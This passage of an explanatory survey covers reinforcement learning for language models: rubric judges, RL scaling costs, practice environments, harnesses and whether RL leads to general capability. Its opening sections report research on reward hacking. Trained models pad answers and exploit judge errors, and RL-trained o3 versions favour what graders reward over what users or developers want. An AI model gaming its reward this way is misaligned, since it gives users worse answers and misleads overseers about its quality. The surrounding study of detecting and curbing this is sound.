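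Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. A bonus of 0.5 is large, so the experiment shows that this damage can happen, but not how often. In the instruction-following experiment, the self-praising model scored 23.7 on a test of that skill, compared with 33.3 without the bonus, but it did slightly better on Arena-Hard, so a general chat test can miss the damage.

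Ordinary judges have weaknesses too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three frontier models then marked the same responses with the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three frontier models.

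With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. Yet before training, only about 10% of its medical marks were false passes. A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy during training, because training favours the responses it wrongly passes. Common errors included passing a response that met only half of a two-part criterion and giving credit for a claim that the response only implied.

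Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's response on 78.4% when they didn't. Completeness improved by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

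The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded including something and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults, so adding material was the easiest way to gain points, as in the bicarbonate example. The evidence is only a correlation. Judges without a rubric may also undervalue completeness, though a more complete medical answer is hardly an improvement if it is less accurate.

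Training can also change how a model treats graders in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined versions of o3 given reinforcement learning to improve their capabilities, without safety training. It found that this training made the models increasingly likely to put what they believed a grader rewarded ahead of what users or developers wanted.

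### Stronger judges, changing rubrics and human checks

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share of new passes that the frontier models rejected stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise over time. The trained model's HealthBench score kept improving until the end of training, whereas with GPT-4o mini as the judge it peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. But a better judge costs more per response, and it can't correct a rubric that doesn't cover important mistakes.

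Changing the rubric during training makes it harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. They hid the same criteria for every response to a prompt so that the scores remained comparable. In the bicarbonate example, repeating the patient's details would add nothing to the score at any step that hid the criterion rewarding it.

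Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was too expensive to use as the training judge, measured quality. With the full rubric, Qwen3-8B's score on a set of research questions peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46% by step 600. With half the criteria hidden, it peaked at 69.8% and fell to about 53%. Hiding criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it, perhaps because padding still raised the reward when the relevant criterion was visible and did not lower it when the criterion was hidden.

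Stopping at the peak would have worked better than either full run, but the training reward doesn't show when the peak occurs. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require a panel of frontier models. They had the model write responses with the rubric in its instructions, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those responses with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the point where the frontier models' scores peaked. *RubricArmor* instead tries to repair faults in the rubric before training starts.

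All these remedies rely on models to judge quality, so people still have to check the judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their frontier models with human graders in medicine and science, and found about as much agreement as human graders have with one another on HealthBench. For *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a medical model, people checked the rubrics, and 4 of 130 checks failed. A doctor also marked 200 examples, each pairing a response with a criterion. GPT-4.1, the evaluation judge, agreed with the doctor more closely than the 8-billion-parameter training judge did. *ClinAlign* (2026) has physicians revise the rubrics before training.

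These checks are useful, but they test the rubrics and judges, not whether doctors prefer the trained model's answers. GPT-4o mini's passes also became less reliable as training went on, so developers who rely on human audits need to repeat them on new responses throughout training.

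## What more training and longer reasoning cost and return

A developer pays for reinforcement learning once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each improves performance, because developers of frontier models publish few training curves and hardly any figures for computation. In one of the most detailed attempts to work this out, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded in October 2025 that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over, and that most further gains from it would have to come from longer, more expensive answers.

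### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He assumed Anthropic had built the newer model from the older one. Using data from Epoch AI, he drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different output lengths and read off the score it would get at the older model's length. He treated the difference between that score and the older model's as the gain at equal length, and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

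| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The reasoning model scored 28 points higher than the older one on MATH, but it used up to 30 times as many tokens, which made its answers up to about 30 times as expensive.

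Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half the gain to training and half to longer reasoning. They measured the effect of training by switching off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, but it still wrote about twice as much as the older model. Ord's method corrects for this difference in length, but it depends on his guess about the starting model. It also uses a straight line, which cannot be right near 0% or 100%, though he found that the gain at equal length was still much smaller than the gain from longer reasoning when he used curved lines.

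The split shows how much of the improvement users must pay for with every answer. The older model might not have gained 28 points by writing 30 times as much, because the ability to use that length may have come from reinforcement learning.

### Ord's reading of the o1 chart

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published later the same month, Ord asked what further reinforcement learning would add. His main evidence is the pair of plots in OpenAI's announcement of o1. OpenAI left the numbers off their logarithmic horizontal axes, but Ord reads each as covering a hundredfold range of computation. His argument then has three steps:

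1. Using 100 times more computation per answer raised o1's accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase.
2. Using 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase, which is roughly half as much.
3. At half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20% to 80% through training alone would therefore take about 10⁴, or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning.

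By the same rule, ten times more reinforcement learning is worth about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

The figure of 10,000 is only rough, because the slopes determine an exponent and so rounding them can change the result a lot. At 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in training, a gain of 60 points takes 3.6 such increases, or about 4,300 times more training. That is still far more than 100 times, so the conclusion holds.

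Ord checked the rule against a chart from the launch of o3, which covers a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning across o1 and o3. Accuracy on another version of the AIME rose 62 points, from about 26% to 88%, close to the 66 points implied by the slope of the first chart. He also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to match its scores, which fits the rule because o3 had received about ten times as much reinforcement learning. On two benchmarks, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5. This comparison is weaker support because Ord had to assume that GPT-5 received another tenfold increase, and the models may differ in other ways.

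He then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining computation than the one before. Earlier estimates suggest that matching the gain from one such step takes about 1,000 (10³) times more computation per answer. Doubling the exponent gives 1,000,000 (10⁶) times more computation for reinforcement learning. The unrounded slopes give about 280,000 times more, and the earlier estimates are also rough.

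### Why the same increase becomes expensive

Reinforcement learning could be worthwhile despite gaining so little per unit of computation because developers initially used very little computation for it. The table shows how a tenfold increase in computation for reinforcement learning changes the training total, counting pretraining as 1.

| Reinforcement learning before the increase | Total before | Total after | Total multiplied by |
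|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

Under Ord's rule, the improvement is the same in every row. In the first row, it takes 9% more training computation, which is worthwhile because the alternative is to triple the length of every answer. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pretraining, the same improvement takes 5.5 times as much total training computation.

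Public information about where developers fall in this table is patchy. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 processor-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining computation. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning and pretraining used about the same amount of computation for that model. In October 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that ratio.

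His estimate for 2026 leaves more room for growth. Writing as an outsider in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he suggested that reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it used as much computation as pretraining. He thought companies could then afford a further tenfold increase, because GPT-4.5 had already used ten times more pretraining computation than its predecessor.

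By Ord's rule, those two increases together would help as much as ten times more reasoning per answer, which could add 30 points on a test like the AIME. He expected "appreciable slowing" only from 2027, so the rapid gains of 2026, such as those on FrontierMath, are consistent with his forecast. He also thought companies would divide their computation among the methods according to how much each doubling helps, perhaps in a ratio of 3:1:2 for pretraining, reinforcement learning and answering. Reinforcement learning would then stay at a third of pretraining and never reach the rows of the table that require the most computation.

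### How little each attempt teaches

Ord offers a reason why reinforcement learning might return so little. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he compares how much information the two kinds of training provide. In pretraining the model sees the correct next token after every prediction, which he estimates gives it about 3 bits of new information for most of the run. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, it writes a whole attempt and learns only whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information is

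H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. On long software tasks, where Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens, the ratio is a hundred times larger.

R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during reinforcement learning, so checking its answers provided at most 5.3 million bits of information, less than a megabyte. Pretraining provided about 44 trillion bits, assuming 3 bits per token. For the same amount of computation, reinforcement learning provided roughly 300,000 times less information than pretraining, yet it raised the model's AIME score by 62 points.

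A few bits of information can evidently improve a model a great deal. Training may need only a few if it mostly makes the model choose better among approaches it already knows, since picking one approach out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. Teaching the model something the base model lacks could take far more.

Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that much of the information in pretraining, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, is of little use. Partial credit could provide more than 1 bit per attempt. A rubric with seven yes-or-no criteria could provide up to 7 bits, although some of those bits would reflect the judge's mistakes.

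### Whether the o1 slope still applies

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer answers, but it doubts the 10,000-fold figure. Ord read his slopes from a few points on axes without numbers, and such trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. The slopes also describe OpenAI's early methods, from a time when reinforcement learning was such a small part of the cost that the company had little reason to make it efficient. Better algorithms and more varied training tasks have probably made it more efficient since.

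Epoch AI supports this with results from Khatri and colleagues, whose training recipe, ScaleRL, improved more than twice as much as GRPO with each tenfold increase in computation. Khatri and colleagues used far less computation than OpenAI, as Epoch AI notes, so the comparison shows that the improvement from each tenfold increase can change a lot, but not how much it has changed for frontier models.

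### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 processor-hours studying how performance grows with reinforcement learning, mostly by training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. They described each run with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after the model has trained with computation C.
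- R₀ is the success rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the curve approaches.
- C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose R₀ = 0.3, A = 0.7 and B = 1. The table compares the sigmoid with a log-linear fit, a straight line on a logarithmic scale like the one Ord drew. The line matches the sigmoid at 0.1, 1 and 10 times C_mid.

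| Computation, as a multiple of C_mid | Sigmoid | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The two match over the middle hundredfold range, so a chart that covers only this range cannot show where the ceiling is. Ord presumes that the o1 data come from the middle of an S-curve. If the ceiling were below 80%, even 10,000 times more reinforcement learning would not reach 80%.

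Khatri and colleagues tested their curve by fitting it to the early part of a run and then continuing the training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted it to the first 50,000 processor-hours, and the run followed the prediction up to 100,000. For a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 hours matched the run up to 45,000. Three repeated runs gave values of A within 0.015 of their average, so they treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

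They also tried the power law usually used for pretraining, R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. When they fitted it to the 8-billion-parameter run from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually succeed on every attempt. The actual curve levelled off near 0.65, close to the sigmoid's prediction of 0.645. Leaving out more of the early data lowered the power law's prediction to 0.74 but did not change the sigmoid's.

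They did not report a test of a log-linear fit. The best result for that fit is Ord's check against the o3 chart, where the slope from the o1 chart held fairly well over a wider range. But the o3 curve ended at 88%, and another tenfold increase at the same slope would take it past 100%, so the slope must soon fall. The sigmoid has predicted results only two or three times beyond the data used to fit it. Neither fit's record is enough to support a forecast for a million times more training.

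The ceiling also applies only to one model trained in one way on one set of problems. The team trained it repeatedly on the same mathematics problems, about 53,000 of them, and measured its success on 1,000 others from the same collection. Part of the levelling off could therefore come from running out of new problems. Adding harder problems would produce a new curve, to which this ceiling might not apply.

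Some choices raised the ceiling, A, considerably. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Allowing longer attempts (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) also raised it, although progress was slower at first. The larger Llama-4 Scout had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the smaller model while using a sixth as much computation for reinforcement learning.

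Other choices mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, a step Dr. GRPO removed, made little difference. Replacing the objective in the ScaleRL recipe with DAPO's left the ceiling about the same but lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. If C_mid stays the same, the model needs about 16% more compute to reach 90% of its total gain.

A developer near the ceiling would therefore gain almost nothing from ten times more of the same training, even less than Ord's rule suggests, but might gain a lot from a larger base model or better training problems.

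### The falling price of a given result

Epoch AI's other objection is that even if a new ability is expensive at first, the price of reaching the same level falls quickly. On FrontierMath, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. That is about 9 times fewer tokens, but each token cost more with the newer model, so the total cost fell by a factor of about 3. At that pace, the cost would fall by a factor of about 5 over a full year.

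Epoch AI's rough estimate of the overall trend is a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. A result that costs $50,000 when a model first achieves it would cost between $5,000 and $10,000 a year later, and between $500 and $2,000 after two years. Several changes contribute:

- Distillation lets smaller models imitate the reasoning of larger ones.
- Developers train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.
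- Better software and newer processors lower the cost of each token.

The trend may overstate the savings on ordinary work. Distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere, and models below a certain size probably cannot handle varied tasks at all. Epoch AI expects the trend might slow for such reasons.

This evidence weakens Ord's claim that the costs are a lasting burden, but it doesn't conflict with his claim that the newest abilities are getting more expensive, because the price of last year's best result can fall even as the price of the best result rises. A company that needs the strongest model would keep paying the higher price, but one that can wait a year or two might pay very little.

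### Larger tasks and higher spending

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) examines whether the newest abilities are getting more expensive. It uses a METR chart that shows how the length of task a model can complete half the time grows with spending. Ord divided the cost of attempting a task by the number of hours a person would need for it, which gives an hourly rate to compare with a human software engineer's, about $120.

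Each model's hourly rate is lowest at a particular task length. At that length, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $0.40 an hour and o3 about $40. The rates rose steeply as the models approached their limits, with Grok 4's reaching $13. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour ones, so the total cost of a task rose from about $10 to about $240.

o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of 1.5 hours, or $525 per attempt. Since half the attempts fail, each success would cost about $1,050 even if someone could recognise the failures at no cost. An engineer would charge $180. However, METR's prices for OpenAI's models were provisional, and Ord warns that they may be several times too high.

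The models that could do longer tasks also tended to have higher hourly costs. In December 2025, Ord described this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but by February 2026 he called it "weak evidence of a noisy trend". The chart covers few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date, which would test the claim more directly.

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that rising spending per task is often harmless. He says models may use more computation than before because they are doing larger tasks, or because more is being spent relative to what a person would cost for the same task.

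Suppose an engineer charges $120 an hour, and a model does a one-hour task for $12. A newer model does a four-hour task for $48. That is four times as much, but still a tenth of what the engineer would charge, and models could keep improving like this without becoming uneconomic. If the four-hour task instead cost $240, the model's cost would rise from a tenth of the engineer's to half. Another fivefold increase relative to the engineer's cost would make the engineer cheaper.

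Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind. He makes an exception for the gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on spending much more relative to human cost. His graphs use invented data to illustrate the distinction, so they are not evidence for his view. Researchers could test his view by checking whether the cost of tasks at the models' limits is doubling faster than the length of those tasks. Ord's hourly rates are an early attempt at this test, and they are weak evidence against Greenblatt's view.

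Replying to readers in the February discussion, Ord added that METR's time horizons may keep rising partly because developers spend more on each task, since the measure does not account for cost. OpenAI's more recent figure of less than $2,000 for each of its ten mathematical results excludes the cost of failures.

Most users also need a success rate well above 50%. If a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task and completes a 70-minute task half the time, it will complete a one-minute task 99% of the time. Ord calculates that if the longer task costs $100, the shorter one should cost about $1.43. But he also cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggesting that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of the length of task that models can complete 99% of the time differ from METR's by a factor of 20, so the price of reliable work is much less certain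 than the price of work that succeeds half the time.

Ord has since asked whether a model gains as much from ten times more tokens as a person does from ten times more time. In METR's chart, the models' curves flatten while the human one keeps rising, which suggests that a model gains less, at least near its limit. GPT-5.6 Sol can work with about a million tokens at once, and beyond that its earlier reasoning has to be summarised. Ord guesses that returns would then fall somewhat, which could make it worthwhile to divide the work among several copies of the model. But ten copies that each wrote 900,000 tokens would also have to rely on summaries, because none of them could read all the others' reasoning in full.

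## Whether this method can lead to general capability

A model would be generally capable if it could do most of the work that people do at a computer, including kinds it had never practised. The optimistic argument for getting there through reinforcement learning has three premises:

1. Developers can turn most valuable work into practice tasks that a grader can score.
2. The skills a model learns on those tasks carry over to other work.
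3. Models will speed up the building of further practice and of better models.

The second premise matters a lot because the less skills carry over, the more kinds of practice developers have to build, and the more often they have to replace them as jobs change.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that the AI laboratories' main research bet is that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce general problem-solving skills, such as making progress for weeks on an open-ended task despite errors and ambiguity. Patel doubts that this bet will succeed.

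OpenAI has publicly committed itself to parts of the argument. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system would work under human supervision and help improve later models. In an April interview, Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discussed extending reinforcement learning beyond subjects where answers are easy to check.

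### How developers build and buy practice

An RL environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises a task and a grader scores the result. The newsletter ChinaTalk describes how a developer might buy one to train a model to make slides. A data company builds a working copy of PowerPoint and hires experts, such as management consultants and designers, to write a rubric or grade sample slides. The developer then has the model make many presentations, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce slides that score well.

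Programming environments are easier to build. Data companies buy other businesses' code repositories, which record bugs along with the changes that fixed them. The developer gives the model the code from before a fix and tests whether the model can fix the bug.

A useful environment needs varied tasks at the right difficulty for the model being trained, so an environment that suits today's model may be useless for its successor. The first version of an environment can also contain bugs or reward the wrong behaviour.

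According to ChinaTalk, American companies sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese AI developers, some of it as RL environments. American developers may pay four or five times the usual price to be the only buyer. A seller without an exclusive deal has good reason to supply as many customers as possible, because another copy costs almost nothing to sell and the product loses value as models improve.

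The trade is good evidence that developers can turn a lot of office software into practice tasks for models, but weaker evidence that they can do the same for office work, much of which takes place between people.

### Work that is hard to simulate

In November 2026, Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, compared the problem to training robots. The company Figure taught a robot to walk in simulation, where it got years of practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment. Researchers have had much less success teaching robots to hammer a nail. The floor stays still while a robot walks on it, but a hammer shifts in the hand, so a technique that works in a slightly inaccurate simulation can fail with a real hammer.

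Lee argues that mathematics and programming are like walking. A Python program follows the same rules in training as in use, and a proof that passes a check in Lean will probably satisfy mathematicians too. Most other professions involve people, whose reactions nobody can simulate accurately. He therefore doubts that AI agents will take over finance, law or architecture in 2027 as they did software engineering in 2026.

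The evidence that most challenges his view comes from GDPval, an OpenAI test of models on tasks from many professions. The model receives documents, such as a spreadsheet of purchase orders, and produces another, such as a list of likely errors. The score is the share of tasks on which graders rate its work at least as good as a professional's. Lee reports that the best score rose from 47.6% to more than 85% in about a year.

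That is a large gain well outside mathematics. But a GDPval task begins after someone has decided what to ask for and gathered the documents, and it ends before anyone acts on the result. This leaves out most of the contact with other people that Lee considers hard to simulate.

Developers could have language models play the clients and colleagues. But a simulated client would probably have the same weakness as a model used as a judge. The model in training could learn what persuades the simulation without learning what persuades a person. Developers could also collect data from real work, as robotics companies do when simulation fails. Lee expects this to be much slower and more expensive, so his argument is strongest as a claim about speed.

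### Attempts that cannot be repeated

Patel argues that a task must be checkable and also easy for the model to attempt many times. Software meets both conditions. A developer can copy a repository and start 16 attempts from the same point. A company can check whether a supplier signed a contract, but it can't return the supplier to the start of the negotiation and try 15 other approaches.

PPO doesn't need repeated attempts at the same problem, because it compares each attempt with a predicted reward. It could therefore learn from a single attempt at each of many different negotiations. But R1-Zero made millions of attempts in training, and no company conducts that many negotiations with suppliers.

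Patel is also concerned that what a model learns in real use seldom changes its parameters. A model working for an accounting firm might discover that one client always reports sales a month late. The harness can save a note about this, but the model's parameters stay the same. Continual learning would let a model keep improving from its own experience, as an employee does. Patel thinks the laboratories are discarding their most valuable data by not learning from deployment.

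In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) used the market for environments to argue against short timelines. Data companies build environments that teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this work would be pointless if models could soon learn such things on the job, and that if they can't, human-like AI isn't close. According to a summary of his talk *What are we scaling?* (2025), he expected human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years.

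The dilemma is weaker than it looks. A company might pay for Excel practice to improve its product next month, whatever it expects in three years. Patel also acknowledges the optimists' argument that enough varied practice could overcome the lack of continual learning. If they are right, the environments would help produce a model that learns on the job, and buying them wouldn't be a sign that such a model is far away.

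Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* gives a more modest reply, expecting developers to release updated models so often that users will experience something like continual learning. It distinguishes this from a model that updates its own parameters after noticing a failure. Frequent releases could include lessons that many users share, but they would do little for the accounting firm, whose knowledge of its client is private and useful to nobody else. Saved notes may be enough for the firm, provided it doesn't need thousands of them.

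*I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, an online reply to Patel, accepts that models need vastly more examples than people do but argues that the comparison measures "the wrong loop". A developer pays to teach a skill once and can then run any number of copies of the model, whereas every new employee has to learn the skill individually. Slow learning is therefore much easier to afford when millions of users need the skill than when only a single firm does.

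### Combining skills with the help of a harness

Even if no developer has built practice tasks for a job, a model might do it by combining skills it already has, which researchers call compositional generalisation. In earlier experiments such as *OMEGA*, models often failed at this. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argue in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that a suitable harness can do much of the combining. Zhang and Khattab first made this argument in a post in July.

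Suppose a model must count how many of 10,000 questions are about a place. A standard harness puts everything into one growing text, which soon becomes unlike anything in the model's training. In a recursive language model (RLM), the harness keeps the list in a file. The main model writes a program that sends 50 questions at a time to fresh copies of the model and adds up their counts. If the list is eight times longer, the program makes eight times as many calls, but each copy still receives 50 questions. Every part of the task therefore resembles something in the model's training, even though the task as a whole is new.

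Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the RLM harness, scores on the long versions rose along with training scores. Without a harness, the model often did better in training but improved much less on the long versions. Training also carried over between subjects that needed the same procedure. For example, learning to find essays in a similar style made the model better at finding similar mathematics problems.

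*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for this. For example, evaluating add(square(double(2)), 1) and keeping only the last digit of each result gives 4, then 6, then 7. In an ordinary chain of thought, every earlier result stays visible. If an inner result often happens to equal the final answer in the training examples, the model can learn to copy it instead of doing the calculation. A recursive model solves each part in a separate context, so it can't see the value it would have copied. In the paper's experiments, the ordinary model eventually matched the recursive one on problems like those in training, but its accuracy collapsed on slightly longer problems, where the recursive model remained accurate.

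These successes all involve new tasks with the same structure as the training tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tested on eight harder benchmarks that mostly needed other procedures. The table gives average scores.

| System | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| RLM harness, no further training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM harness, reinforcement learning on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
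| RLM harness, reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| RLM harness, fine-tuning on synthetic tasks (RLM-27B) | – | 58.5 |

The harness made the weaker model worse, and training on the short tasks only brought it back to about where it had started. The stronger model gained 15.6 points from the harness but only 2.4 more from the training. The benefits of training with a good harness evidently don't transfer to every task.

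The synthetic tasks worked better because Zhang and colleagues tailored them to the benchmarks. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 separate examples from each benchmark and had it design easier tasks that called for a similar procedure. For three benchmarks, the training used ready-made answers in place of real calls to other copies of the model. RLM-27B then used real calls in the test, and its score rose from 53.1 to 71.2 on one of the three, from 13.5 to 15.2 on another and hardly at all on the third. This is a small success for the kind of simulation Lee doubts, though the simulated part was a model reading text, which is much easier to imitate than a client.

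In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how much worse a model does when it has to combine whole tasks. They chose 87 problems that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and put random groups of four in sequence, so that the model saw each new problem only after solving the previous one. If it did as well on each problem as before, it would finish at least 0.975⁴, or 90%, of the sequences. It finished 55.2%, even with two attempts at each problem. When advised to hand the remaining problems to a fresh copy of itself, it finished only 47.2%. After fine-tuning on synthetic examples of these handoffs, it finished 77.5%.

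The 97.5% is probably too high, since the researchers chose the problems partly because the model had solved them. But that selection can't explain the rise from 55.2% to 77.5% on the same problems. The harness let the model combine what it had learned, but only after training had taught it to use the harness that way.

Outside evidence is limited so far. Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, reports that another developer reproduced the transfer with a small Qwen model. Hurley also found that the trained model applied an unsuitable strategy no more often than its base model did. *How good is your harness?* reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, choosing the best harness improved scores about as much as choosing the best model.

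Other researchers think more of the combining happens inside the model. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning works because the model learns reusable skills and ways of passing information between them. The two explanations are compatible, since someone or something still has to decide which skill to use next, and in an RLM the main model does this.

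### Whether predicting text is the right foundation

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that predicting text, the starting point for reasoning models, can't lead to human-level intelligence, because text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by seeing and acting. He favours systems that learn to predict how the world will change in response to their actions.

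Pachocki takes nearly the opposite view in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He argues that new abilities emerge mainly from better prediction in pretraining, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw them out. He measures prediction by log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better prediction.

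On OpenAI's internal code, the value was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%, and expects further abilities to appear at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%.

If Pachocki is right, RL environments matter less than the optimistic argument suggests, and better pretraining matters more. But Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that in Pachocki's own figures GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. By that measure, nearly all the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. Pachocki himself notes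 that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves ability without lowering perplexity.

The curve may also be partly an artefact. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Even if the curve is accurate, the model at 0.76 probably differed from its predecessors in more than pretraining, so its mathematical results can't be credited to better prediction alone.

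Those results are still evidence against LeCun's position if he means that a text predictor can't do original intellectual work. But they provide little evidence about tasks that depend on physical experience. Nearly everything that matters in mathematics is in the symbols on the page, which is unusual and isn't true of a nurse's work, for example.

### Research work inside the laboratories

The third premise would first come true in AI research, because better research agents could improve both the models and the practice those models learn from. Tests of this ability are often unrealistic. METR (2026) notes that the problems in AI research benchmarks are often simpler than work at the frontier, and that most of these benchmarks either lack a human score or have one at only a single time limit. Experiments comparing researchers with and without AI help are also very hard to run.

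OpenAI's records of its own staff are more realistic. *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update with the same title as the September report, gives the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own. From March to October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had on the shorter ones, so the length of task that agents could handle at that level of success had roughly doubled or more in seven months.

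Some of the rise may come from a change in what researchers delegate, as OpenAI acknowledges. The results also differ greatly between kinds of work:

| Research task | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

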